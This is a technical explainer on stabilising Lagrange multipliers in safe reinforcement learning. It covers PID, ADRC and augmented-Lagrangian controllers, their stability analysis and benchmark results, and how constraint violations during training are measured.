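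J_prev starts at zero, so the derivative term counts the whole cost of the first batch as an increase. With K_D = 0.02, a first-batch cost of 65 adds 1.3 to λ for that update only.

### Why the proportional term adds damping

The mass-and-spring analysis by Platt and Barr extends to the new terms. The parameters x follow x′ = −∇f − λ∇g, where g is the cost minus its limit, and under dual ascent λ′ = αg, with α in the role of K_I. A proportional term K_P g in λ adds K_P g′ to λ's rate of change:

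λ′ = αg + K_P g′, with g′ = ∇gᵀx′

Differentiating the equation for x′, as before, and substituting this λ′ gives

x″ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ)x′ + αg∇g = 0

The proportional term leaves the spring force unchanged and adds β∇g∇gᵀ, in Stooke and colleagues' notation, to the damping matrix A. This addition removes energy at the rate K_P(g′)², the gain times the square of the cost's rate of change. A square is never negative, so the term can only add damping. It acts only on parameter changes that affect the cost, so it does not help if A is negative in some other direction.

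The benefit of the proportional term is clearest when the problem has no damping of its own. With a reward of 2x, a cost of x and α = 4, dual ascent oscillates forever. Setting K_P = 1 changes the equation to u″ + u′ + 4u = 0, where u is again the excess over the limit. Each full cycle is then about a fifth as large as the one before. A quadratic penalty has a similar effect, but it requires changing the objective.

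The proportional term does not change the point to which training converges. At that point the cost is constant and equal to its limit, so the proportional and derivative terms are both zero and λ equals the integral term. Without an integral term, the proportional term could keep λ positive only while the cost exceeded its limit, so some violation would be permanent.

### Why the derivative term predicts but can destabilise

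A derivative term K_D g′ in λ adds K_D g″ to λ′. The second derivative of the constraint is

g″ = ∇gᵀx″ + x′ᵀ∇²g x′

and substituting it gives

B x″ + A x′ + (αg + K_D x′ᵀ∇²g x′)∇g = 0, with B = 1 + K_D ∇g∇gᵀ

Here 1 is the identity matrix. B multiplies the acceleration, so it acts as mass, and the derivative term increases that mass in the direction that changes the cost. A larger mass is harder to set in motion, so the cost rises more slowly when the agent starts to pursue reward. It is also harder to stop, so with the same friction and spring, oscillations take longer to die out.

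In training, λ sets the speed at which the parameters move, so the integral term acts like a spring, the proportional term like friction and the derivative term like mass. Control textbooks usually attribute damping to the derivative term instead, which is correct when the controller sets a force, as in a motor pushing a mass.

The extra force, K_D x′ᵀ∇²g x′, depends on how the cost curves along the direction of travel. If the cost is about to rise more steeply, this force pushes it down before the increase appears in the error, which is why Stooke and colleagues describe the derivative method as predictive. If the cost curves downward, the force pushes it up, which opposes the spring force during a violation. They warn that the method may be prone to instability.

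The derivative term can also cause oscillations because it measures a rise in cost only after the rise has happened. In the simple example with cost x, the term responds to each change in cost by pushing the next change in the opposite direction, K_D times as hard. If K_D is above 1 and the term responds to both rises and falls, a rise of 1 causes a fall of K_D, which causes a rise of K_D², and the swings grow. The one-sided derivative prevents this growth because it doesn't respond to falls, but λ still jumps from one update to the next as the term switches on and off.

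### The worked example with all three terms

The earlier example had a reward of −(x − 3)²/2, a cost of x and a limit of 1, so x′ = 3 − x − λ and λ* = 2. With K_I = 1 and no proportional or derivative term, the cost peaked at 2.09 and then fell to 0.82 before settling.

With K_P = 1, nothing changes until the cost reaches its limit. The proportional term is negative below the limit, the integral is zero, and λ stays at zero, so the cost still crosses 1 at a speed of 2. After the crossing, the excess u = x − 1 follows

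u″ + 2u′ + u = 0

The damping coefficient has risen from 1 to 2, the smallest value that prevents oscillation. The solution is u = 2te^(−t), where t is the time since the crossing. It peaks at 2/e, or about 0.74, so the highest cost is about 1.74. The multiplier follows λ = 2(1 − e^(−t)) and rises toward 2 without passing it.

With K_D = 1 and no proportional term, λ equals x′ from the start until the cost reaches its limit. This gives x′ = 3 − x − x′, so x rises at half its former speed, takes twice as long to reach the limit, and crosses it at a speed of 1. While the cost keeps rising, the excess u follows 2u″ + u′ + u = 0, in which the mass is 2. The cost peaks at about 1.90.

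The damping ratio is the friction divided by the least friction that would prevent oscillation. It is 0.5 under integral control alone. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 raises it to 1. Adding a derivative term with K_D = 1 instead lowers it to 0.35 while the cost is rising. Once the cost starts to fall, the one-sided derivative switches off and the ratio returns to 0.5. The cost then drops to 0.85, whereas it would drop to 0.73 with a two-sided derivative.

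| Terms | Speed at the limit | Highest cost | Highest λ | Lowest cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_I = 1 | 2 | 2.09 | 2.33 | 0.82 |
| K_I = 1, K_P = 1 | 2 | 1.74 | approaches 2 from below | stays above 1 |
| K_I = 1, K_D = 1 | 1 | 1.90 | 2.27 | 0.85 |
| K_I = 1, K_P = 1, K_D = 1 | 1 | 1.64 | approaches 2 from below | stays above 1 |

The proportional term lowers the peak but barely changes the total violation. The integral term must eventually supply all of λ* = 2, so the errors must add up to 2/K_I. The area above the limit is 2.0 with K_P = 1, compared with 2.3 for the first violation under integral control. A larger K_P spreads the same total over a longer time. At K_P = 9, the cost peaks at 1.19 but is still 0.1 over the limit seven units of time after the crossing.

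The proportional term allows a larger K_I. With K_I = 4 and K_P = 3, the cost still does not oscillate. It peaks at 1.37, and the total excess is 0.5. Under integral control alone with K_I = 4, the cost peaked at 1.71 and dropped to 0.68.

If K_I is zero and K_P is 1, the cost settles at 2 and stays there. Even K_P = 9 leaves it at 1.2.

### Changes to the policy update

A controller that changes λ quickly makes the policy harder to train. Stooke and colleagues trained the policy with PPO but changed the objective, the critics and the handling of noise.

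To keep the policy updates steady, they divide the objective by 1 + λ, which leaves the best policy for any given λ unchanged. With u now standing for λ/(1 + λ), the policy moves in the direction

(1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C

They used the same division for the dual ascent baseline, so it does not explain the difference between the methods.

When λ is already high, the division reduces the effect of changes in λ, so the proportional term is much weaker in practice. Stooke and colleagues suggest that a controller could set u directly, since the gradient is linear in u, but they did not test this.

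Tessler et al. and Paternain et al. combined reward and penalty into a single reward and used one critic, which becomes outdated when λ changes. For example, if a state leads to a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, its combined value is 8 at λ = 1 but 4 at λ = 3, and the critic has to learn the new value from experience. Stooke et al. train separate critics for reward and cost and combine their outputs using the current λ, so a jump in λ takes effect immediately.

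Noise is a bigger problem for the new terms than for the integral, where positive and negative noise cancels over time. Stooke and colleagues therefore feed the proportional term a moving average of the error, in which each new batch has a weight of 5% and the old average keeps 95%. If the noise in successive batches is independent, this cuts its typical size to about a sixth. However, the average needs about 14 batches to cover half of a sudden change, so the proportional term in the experiments responds more slowly than the one in the derivation.

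The derivative term uses a moving average that gives 90% of the weight to its previous value. The controller compares this average with its value 15 iterations earlier. A steady rise is 15 times as large over 15 iterations as over one, while the noise in the comparison grows far less.

### Making λ independent of the reward scale

Since λ* scales with the rewards, the three gains and the starting value of λ must scale with them to give the same training run. To avoid this retuning, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

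s = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The update direction becomes (1 − u)∇J − u s∇J_C. At λ = 1, the reward and cost terms have equal magnitude, whatever the units of the reward. The ratio s also moves λ* towards 1. At the best policy within the limit, the unscaled gradients satisfy ∇J = λ*∇J_C, so s equals the old λ* and the new multiplier is 1. In the worked example, the reward has slope 2 at the limit and the cost has slope 1, so s = 2 and λ = 1.

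Stooke and colleagues tested this by multiplying rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in a task where a simple simulated robot drives to a series of goals, with a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Without the ratio, the three runs differed greatly. Multiplying rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing every gain by 10, and λ had still not reached its final value when training ended. With the ratio, costs and returns were almost identical across the three scales. Results were similar for a four-legged robot under integral control. They also tried a ratio based on how far a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each shift the policy, measured by KL divergence, which worked but gave less uniform runs.

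Even with this ratio, λ* varies between tasks. Spoor and colleagues used the ratio in all their runs, and at a cost limit of 25 the best fixed weight ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across eight tasks. One likely reason is that noise in gradients estimated from samples increases their length, so the measured ratio differs from the ratio of the true slopes. The gains also still depend on the units of the cost. Multiplying both the costs and the limit by ten also multiplies the error by ten, so the same gains produce a λ ten times as large.

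### The Safety Gym experiments

The 18 benchmark environments in Safety Gym combine different robots, tasks and difficulty levels. Ray and colleagues randomised the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. In their tests, agents trained with Lagrangian methods did better than those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate algorithm that computes a penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. Dual ascent was therefore a strong baseline when Stooke and colleagues compared it with their method in 2020.

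They ran their main comparison on four tasks:

| Robot | Task | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point, a simple robot that moves in a plane | Reach goals, level 1 | 25 |
| Car | Press buttons, level 1 | 50 |
| Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints | Reach goals, level 2 | 50 |
| Doggo | Press buttons, level 1 | 200 |

The level reflects the number and type of hazards. The robots sense hazards and goals only coarsely, and hazards often lie on the way to the goal. PPO trained on reward alone far exceeded all of these limits.

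For each task, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, with four runs per setting. They scored the violations in a run by adding up the excess cost over all iterations:

Σₖ (D(πₖ) − d)₊

D(πₖ) is the average undiscounted cost of an episode under the policy at iteration k. Safe iterations do not offset unsafe ones in this sum, but safe episodes offset unsafe ones within an iteration because their costs are averaged first.

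In the goal task with Doggo, integral control alone could not remove the oscillations without lowering return. Adding K_P = 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. K_I could therefore be off by a factor of several hundred and still give a good result. Without proportional control, no value of K_I achieved the same combination of high return and low total violation. In all four tasks, proportional control reduced total violation when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated.

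In the button task with Doggo, the multiplier jumped between extremes under integral control with K_I = 0.1, which lowered the return. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u stayed fairly steady despite the noise, so the agent could learn about the reward in every iteration and its return stayed high. Most of the cost oscillations also disappeared.

In the same task, adding a derivative term slowed the cost's approach to the limit and removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for Car. With the derivative term, the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. A slow approach gives people monitoring a system time to step in.

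Stooke and colleagues describe these results as a new state of the art over the benchmarks of Ray and colleagues. The evidence for the proportional term is fairly strong because the improvement appears in four tasks and over a wide range of K_I. For the derivative term, Stooke and colleagues show individual learning curves rather than a similar sweep. They also chose the gains by hand, and four runs per setting is few for such a noisy method. Later independent tests, including those by Spoor and colleagues, found no single update rule that was best for all tasks and cost limits.

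### The method in OmniSafe

Many researchers now use the method through the software library *OmniSafe* (2023), which provides a common framework for safe reinforcement learning algorithms, with tested code and documentation. Its *Case Study* reports that PID control markedly reduces the extreme constraint violations that occur with dual ascent.

The PID code in OmniSafe follows the algorithm closely. It clips the integral at zero, uses moving averages for the proportional and derivative terms, and computes a one-sided derivative from the current average and an earlier one. It multiplies each error by K_I before adding it to the integral, and it starts the integral at the developer's initial value of λ. Spoor and colleagues ran it with a derivative delay of 10 updates and a smoothing factor of 0.95 for both moving averages, close to the original delay of 15 and smoothing factors of 0.95 and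 0.9.

OmniSafe also adds a maximum for λ, which Spoor and colleagues set to 100. If the objective is divided by 1 + λ, a λ of 100 already gives the cost 99% of the weight, so the cap barely changes the update. The cap also does not limit the integral, which can keep growing during a long violation and then hold λ at its maximum well after the cost has fallen. The cap applies only when the developer switches off two optional normalisations. One of them keeps both the integral and λ between 0 and 1, which resembles the direct control of u that Stooke and colleagues left untested.

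OmniSafe's code is a sound basis for reimplementing the method, but the formula in its comments is not. The code correctly computes λ afresh at each update, whereas the formula adds the three PID terms to the previous λ. A controller that followed the formula would accumulate the proportional term, turning it into integral control, and would integrate the integral term a second time. It would have more lag than dual ascent and lose the damping that the proportional term should provide.

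### Choosing gains and proving stability

Stooke and colleagues give no rule for choosing the gains and leave the theory of good values to future work. They tuned theirs by hand, which they present as a sign that the method is easy to use. Spoor and colleagues chose very different values, setting K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, and acknowledge that they tested only this configuration. With K_P equal to K_I, the proportional term contributes no more than one extra batch would add to the integral term, so it can add very little damping.

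The mathematical argument covers a simplified version of training. Platt and Barr's proof also applies with the new terms because those terms are zero at the solution, but it still requires a positive definite damping matrix, which a neural network does not guarantee. The derivation also assumes exact gradients, immediate measurements and infinitely small steps. It leaves out the smoothing, the division by 1 + λ and the floor at λ = 0.

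The existing convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning do not cover the PID Lagrangian method because they require λ to change more slowly than the policy, and a proportional term can change λ substantially in one iteration. Stooke and colleagues hope that treating training as a dynamical system will eventually relax this requirement.

Delay alone can make a larger K_P amplify oscillations instead of damping them, contrary to the simple analysis. This happens in the worked example with K_I = 1 when training moves in steps of a third of a time unit and λ is computed from the cost before the latest policy update. K_P = 1 still works well, but at K_P = 3 each swing is larger than the last until λ hits its floor.

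## Other ways to steady the multiplier

Developers have to find the PID Lagrangian method's gains by trial and error, and the method holds λ constant during each policy update, however far the policy moves. More recent methods change the controller's target, the objective, the size of the policy's correction, or the number of multipliers.

### A moving target and a disturbance estimate

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which Han introduced in 1998, is a method for controlling systems that are hard to model. It treats everything a simple model leaves out as one disturbance, estimates that disturbance from measurements and cancels it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use ADRC to set λ in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*.

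Their first change is to the setpoint. Early policies are often far over the limit, and a large error makes λ jump. The ADRC controller therefore follows a reference r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit d:

r″ = −2c r′ − c²(r − d)

The constant c sets how fast the target tightens. Suppose the cost is initially steady at 65, the limit is 25 and c is 0.1 per update. The reference is then about 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. A cost on this path counts as on target, so the method allows some early violations by design. If training starts below the limit, the reference rises towards it, and λ restrains an agent whose cost climbs faster than the reference.

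The second change is an observer, which estimates how the cost would move without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues model the cost y as

y″ = f − λ

where f covers everything else, including the agent's learning and the noise. The main text of the paper prints +λ, which would mean that a heavier penalty pushes the cost up. Substituting −λ for the control signal fixes the model and the observer, and the paper's appendix uses this corrected sign.

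Since f = y″ + λ, the controller can infer f from the recent movement of the cost and the penalty it applied. Its estimate f̂ approaches f at a rate ω. With e = y − r for the distance from the reference, the equations are:

f̂′ = ω(f − f̂)

λ = k₁e + k₂e′ + f̂ − r″

If the estimate is exact, the error follows e″ + k₂e′ + k₁e = 0, which describes a spring of stiffness k₁ with friction k₂. Eliminating f̂ gives

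λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + (k₂ + ω)e′ + ωk₁∫e − r″

With a constant reference, this is a PID controller with K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω. The observer therefore uses no information that a PID controller lacks. ADRC differs in its moving target and in recalculating ω, and hence all three gains, during training. (The paper's pseudocode computes K_D as ω + k₁, which disagrees with the derivation.)

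In this model, λ acts as a force, so the derivative term acts as friction. If f is constant, a PID controller is stable only when K_P K_D is greater than K_I. Positive values of k₁, k₂ and ω always satisfy this condition, but dual ascent cannot, because its K_P and K_D are both zero. Zhang and colleagues call dual ascent a special case of their method, but that requires a negative k₂. In practice, dual ascent often settles because training itself adds friction, which the model includes in f.

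The theory sets a lower bound on ω that depends on how sensitive f is to the cost and its rate of change. Nobody knows these sensitivities in advance, so the algorithm estimates them from differences between successive costs. That is risky with noisy data, since dividing by a small change in cost can give a very large number. Developers still have to choose c, k₁ and k₂. At the default values, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, the model predicts oscillations that shrink by only about 10% per cycle, even with a perfect observer. The theory therefore explains the good results poorly.

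### How ADRC performed

Zhang and colleagues compared the three controllers on 12 tasks in OmniSafe, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of training episodes that exceeded the limit under PPO, with the spread across seeds.

| Task | Dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush: push a box to a goal | 68 ± 19 | 62 ± 11 | 42 ± 15 |
| CarButton: press the correct button | 90 ± 19 | 85 ± 17 | 50 ± 17 |
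| RacecarGoal: reach a goal | 81 ± 19 | 72 ± 25 | 47 ± 22 |
| RacecarPush: push a box to a goal | 58 ± 22 | 71 ± 24 | 47 ± 17 |

The ranges for PID and ADRC overlap on three of these four tasks, so any single row is weak evidence of a difference between them. But ADRC had the lowest violation rate under PPO on all 12 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It was less consistent with two other training algorithms, DDPG and TD3, where PID or dual ascent sometimes had fewer violations.

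To separate the two changes, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time on RacecarGoal. The full method exceeded the limit in 33% of episodes. The rate was 65% without the moving reference and 54% without the observer component, which left the gains fixed at the PID baseline's values. PID itself had a rate of 79%. A second table in the paper swaps the 65% and the 54%, so it is unclear which change matters more. The paper gives no spread for these figures, and they don't fit the main comparison well. On CarButton, the full method had a rate of 94% in this test, but averaged 50% across the five seeds in the main comparison.

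The method also remains sensitive to its settings. On RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 20% with k₁ = 0.01 and 70% with k₁ = 1. On CarPush, k₁ = 1 gave 86%, worse than PID. Tightening the reference faster generally raised the violation rate on RacecarGoal, from 34% at c = 0.05 to 63% at c = 0.25.

Some of ADRC's advantage over PID may come from a weak baseline. The PID controller used K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01 on every task, and these gains are unstable in the paper's model. When Zhang and colleagues raised K_D to 1 on CarPush, the violation rate fell from 67% to 51%, but the violations became larger and the reward fell. ADRC can also lower reward during training. A simulated hopping robot earned about 1,160 under ADRC and 1,370 under PID while learning, although the final ADRC policy earned slightly more.

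### A quadratic penalty in the objective

Augmented Lagrangian methods leave the multiplier's integral control in place and add a second penalty to the objective. With g = J_C − d for the excess cost, the policy maximises

J − λg − (ρ/2)(g₊)²

where ρ is the penalty factor and g₊ is g when positive and zero otherwise. The slope of the squared term is proportional to g, so the policy responds as if the multiplier were λ + ρg₊. A violation therefore strengthens the penalty immediately, while λ is still catching up.

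Above the limit, this looks like a proportional term with K_P = ρ, and the two add the same friction in the mass-and-spring analysis. In the worked example with the boldly driven robot, ρ = 1 and K_I = 1 give the same peak cost, 1.74, as K_P = 1.

A PID controller and a quadratic penalty behave differently when a policy update consists of many small steps. The controller measures the cost before the update and keeps λ fixed throughout, while the quadratic penalty changes with each step. Suppose that in the worked example the integral term is already correct, the cost is 0.1 over the limit, and one update lasts one unit of time. With K_P = 3, the extra penalty stays at 0.3 for the whole update and pushes the cost to 0.15 below the limit, so the next swing is larger than the last. With ρ = 3, the penalty shrinks as the cost falls, and the update ends with the cost 0.002 above the limit. However,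 the quadratic penalty depends on the current cost, and the algorithm can't run new episodes during an update to measure it. It has to predict the cost from old samples, and the prediction gets worse as the policy changes.

A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would need an infinite ρ to enforce the limit exactly, because the penalty vanishes as the excess does. In an augmented Lagrangian, λ supplies the lasting part. Dai and colleagues, whose Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO) applies the idea to PPO, show that near the solution the excess is roughly

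g ≈ (λ* − λ)/ρ

If λ is 0.5 too low and ρ is 10, the cost exceeds its limit by about 0.05. A larger ρ makes an outdated multiplier less harmful. APPO uses a version of the penalty that also acts below the limit, where it lowers the effective multiplier to zero at g = −λ/ρ. APPO updates the multiplier itself with λ ← (λ + ρg)₊, so ρ is also the integral gain.

APPO starts with a modest ρ and multiplies it by a fixed factor whenever its measure of violation exceeds 1/ρ. This saves developers from guessing the right value, but the rule never lowers ρ. At ρ = 0.2 the threshold is 5, and noise in a small batch of episodes can easily push the measure above that. The paper's printed training objective also subtracts the current excess where the derivation adds it, so the signs are worth checking before implementing APPO.

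Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight tasks. In one, a simple robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25. APPO's return was 23.6, compared with 16.2 for a dual-ascent method and 11.3 for PID. All three had an average cost below the limit. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to run, APPO and PID performed almost equally well.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use a penalty that acts only above the limit, and they update λ more slowly than the policy. They also add a term to each multiplier update:

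λ ← (λ + αg + K(J_C − J_C,old))₊

The new term is called momentum, but it works differently from the momentum that Sohrabi and colleagues criticised. λ adds up its updates, and the changes in cost sum to the current cost minus the first one. As long as λ stays above zero, the new term is therefore a proportional term, and the method has two sources of the same damping.

Ding and colleagues prove that a finite ρ is enough if λ is already close to λ*. They also prove that training converges, but they assume that the simplified dynamics can only end up at stationary points that meet the limits. This assumption rules out permanent cycles, so the proof is less informative about oscillations. They report better safety and reward than competing methods on simulated tasks ranging from balancing a pole to walking on four legs. In a physical test, which is rare among these methods, they transferred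 a policy without further training to a robot that assembles gears, and they report more successes and lower peak contact forces.

A related approach removes the multiplier and starts penalising the agent before it reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic barrier, which gives the cost a weight of 1/(τ|g|) as g approaches zero from below, up to a maximum of τ. The weight depends only on the current cost, so past errors do not accumulate in it, but the cost settles below the limit. In the worked example, where λ* is 2, it would settle 0.05 below the limit with τ = 10. If λ* were greater than τ, the cost would stay above the limit, because the weight could not rise any further.

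Yang and colleagues also state that the total violation of Lagrangian methods exceeds that of their own method by an amount that grows without bound. That can't be true in general, because once a Lagrangian method stops exceeding its limit, its total stops growing too.

### Scaling the correction to the slope of the cost

The same excess over the cost limit can require very different changes in the policy. If the cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters, a small step brings it back to the limit and a large one overshoots, but a small step achieves little if the cost is nearly flat. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) build this sensitivity into the policy update in Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (*CSPO*).

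They start from the smallest parameter change that would bring the cost back to its limit if the cost were linear:

Δθ = −g∇g / ‖∇g‖²

The length of this step is g/‖∇g‖. For an excess of 10, it is 2 where the slope is 5 and only 0.2 where the slope is 50. Closing the whole gap at once would be too aggressive with noisy gradients, so CSPO aims to close a fraction α of it. Rather than taking the step directly, it adds a penalty whose gradient points the same way, and the effective multiplier becomes

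λ + αg₊ / ‖∇g‖²

CSPO is therefore an augmented Lagrangian method whose penalty coefficient, ρ = α/‖∇g‖², adapts to the size of the cost gradient. A quadratic penalty adds friction of ρ‖∇g‖² along the cost gradient, so in CSPO the friction is always about α. Multiplying all costs by ten leaves CSPO's correction unchanged, whereas it would change the correction from a PID controller with fixed gains. CSPO still updates λ by dual ascent, with a step size that depends on the units of cost.

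The correction is zero once the cost is within its limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem. It doesn't guarantee recovery from every violation. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step reduces the excess cost if that excess is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward's effect on the update can still outweigh the constraint's until λ has grown.

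They tested CSPO against 11 other methods on nine tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. These are some of the final returns, each followed by the average cost:

| Task | CSPO | APPO | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 23.1 / 24.3 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 2,961 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
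| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,230 / 23.6 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,771 / 23.1 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 |

CSPO had the highest return within the limit on all four navigation tasks, although its lead was often small, but PID did much better than CSPO on HalfCheetah. The comparison with APPO and dual ascent is the most informative, because CSPO becomes dual ascent when α is zero and closely resembles APPO when the slope is ignored.

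Belouadah and colleagues also found that the humanoid policy took an average of 2.3 epochs to get back within the limit where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep. According to the algebra, the scaling should make recovery take about as long in both cases. They interpret the slower recovery as useful caution, but noise may be part of the reason, since it inflates the measured slope and so weakens the correction. They acknowledge that the method relies on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly.

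The choice of α also matters. The experiments used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, where larger and more sudden violations were expected. When the severity of violations is hard to predict, the suggested α is the excess over the limit divided by the limit, capped at 1.

### A multiplier for every state

A separate limit for each state is stricter than a limit on the average cost, but each limit needs its own multiplier. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so researchers train a neural network that takes a state x and outputs its multiplier λ(x).

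Networks that assign a multiplier λ(x) to each state x tend to oscillate more than a single multiplier, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Each λ(x) lags behind the policy, as in ordinary dual ascent, and the network spreads the errors to similar states. Raising the multiplier at the edge of a hazard can also raise it on safe ground nearby, making the agent too cautious there. Once the agent avoids the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it. The network can then lose the high multiplier it had learned for the hazard, and the agent returns to it.

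Ordinary gradient ascent on the network's weights makes this worse. For example, a network might have a single weight w, with λ equal to w in state A and 3w in state B. If only A violates its limit and gradient ascent raises w by 0.1 in response, λ rises by 0.1 in A and by 0.3 in B, even though B is within its limit.

The proposed method, ALaM, first computes a target for each sampled state and then trains the network to match the targets:

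target(x) = (λ(x) + ρF(x))₊

Here F(x) measures the expected future violations from state x. In the example, the target for B would not change, so a network with enough weights could learn to raise λ in A alone. ALaM also adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. If λ(x) is out of date, the term ρF(x) still penalizes the policy immediately in that state. As in APPO, ρ grows while violations exceed 1/ρ, but ALaM caps ρ.

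ALaM's choice of F may leave some multipliers too high. F is the discounted number of future unsafe steps, which the constraint requires to be zero. The true value of F is never negative, so the target is never below the current λ(x). If a multiplier rises too far, for example because the cost network overestimated a risk, it has no systematic way to come down.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge if reward is concave and F is convex in the policy. Reinforcement learning problems generally lack these properties. Describing policies by their shares of time avoids this problem for a single limit, but the paper leaves the extension to infinitely many limits unsolved. The proof also assumes that the networks represent every function exactly. In experiments, the method achieved better safety and return than existing methods, and the learned multipliers reliably identified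 risky states. When the researchers tried APPO's penalty on its own, it did little to stabilize a multiplier network.

### Assumptions, settings and evidence

| Method | What the theory assumes | Main settings | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRC | Disturbances change at a limited rate | k₁, k₂, c | Its authors |
| APPO | A large enough ρ, with the policy near its optimum | Initial ρ and its growth factor | Its authors and the CSPO team |
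| PPO-EAL | λ near λ* and no permanent cycles | ρ, K, step size for λ | Its authors |
| CSPO | Smooth reward and cost, bounded gradients | α, step size for λ | Its authors |
| ALaM | Concave reward, convex constraints, exact networks | Initial ρ, growth factor, maximum, update interval | Its authors |

Dai and colleagues reported that APPO outperformed earlier methods across their tasks. When Belouadah and colleagues, a competing team, retested it, APPO beat dual ascent on PointGoal and Hopper but had lower returns on Ant and HalfCheetah. The retest makes a general advantage for APPO less likely, but it does not refute the original results because the tasks and settings differed.

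PID's results vary even more. It achieved high returns in the original experiments, but in the CSPO tests its return on PointGoal was less than a third of dual ascent's. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and PID's performance depends heavily on its gains. When a new method beats PID by a wide margin, the choice of gains may explain part of the difference.

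## Constraint violation during training: how it is counted and what tests show

Comparisons between controllers depend on how researchers count violations as well as on how they choose gains. When a paper reports that a method satisfies its cost limit, it may mean any of four things:

1. The final policy has an average cost within the limit.
2. The cost averaged over the whole of training is within the limit.
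3. Every policy during training has an average cost within the limit.
4. Every episode has a cost within the limit.

An agent that keeps every episode within the limit meets all four descriptions, but most agents meet only some of them. Suppose the limit is 25 and training passes through six policies:

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 60 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
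| Cost minus limit | 35 | −15 | 15 | −20 | −10 | −5 |
| Excess over limit | 35 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final policy is within the limit, and the average cost over training is exactly 25 because the four safe policies offset the two unsafe ones. But the first policy's cost was more than twice the limit. The final policy may also have unsafe episodes, since 20 is only its average cost.

### Measures of violation

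Researchers use several measures, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | Cost minus limit, added over all policies | Violations that safe policies cancel |
| Summed violation | Only the excess, added over all policies | Whether the total comes from one bad policy or many slightly bad ones |
| Violation rate | Share of policies, episodes or time steps over the limit | How far over the limit they are |
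| Tail quantile | The cost that, say, 99% of episodes stay below | Anything worse than that |

In the example, the signed sum is 0, the summed violation is 50 and the violation rate is one policy in three. The measures can also rank methods differently. In the ADRC experiments, a larger derivative gain made PID's violations less frequent but larger.

Noise affects the summed violation and the violation rate even when a controller works perfectly. If a policy's true average cost is exactly at the limit and is measured with a typical error of 14, as in the earlier example with 13 episodes per batch, about half of its batches will appear to exceed the limit. The measured excess will average about 5.6 across all batches, so 500 batches will produce a summed violation of about 2,800 without any real violation. Stooke and colleagues also estimated their summed violations from training data, so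 part of each total is probably noise. This matters more for judging how safe one method is than for comparing methods that hold the cost equally close to the limit.

### Ruling out cancellation

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, which adds up how far each policy falls short. For a cost limit, there are two versions:

weak regret = Σₖ (J_C(πₖ) − d)

strong regret = Σₖ (J_C(πₖ) − d)₊

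Weak regret is the signed sum, and strong regret is the summed violation. A regret bound is useful if it is sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of episodes K, because the average regret per episode then shrinks to zero. If training repeated the six policies above forever, weak regret would return to zero after each cycle, but strong regret would grow by 50 per cycle.

Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the known guarantees for dual ascent with simultaneous policy updates covered only weak regret. They left open whether such a method could achieve sublinear strong regret. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, proved that it can for problems with finitely many states and actions and fixed-length episodes.

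The weaker guarantee reflects how the algorithm behaves. Under dual ascent, the average of all policies approaches the solution while individual policies may circle around it. To bound strong regret, Müller and colleagues needed last-iterate convergence, which means that the latest policy itself approaches the best reward and the limit. They obtained it with two changes. The first is a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. This gives the objective the curvature that a CMDP otherwise lacks. The second change makes the multiplier leak:

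λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

Here η is the step size. The algorithm keeps λ between zero and a maximum. It also shrinks λ by a small fraction at every update, so older errors gradually count less in the running sum.

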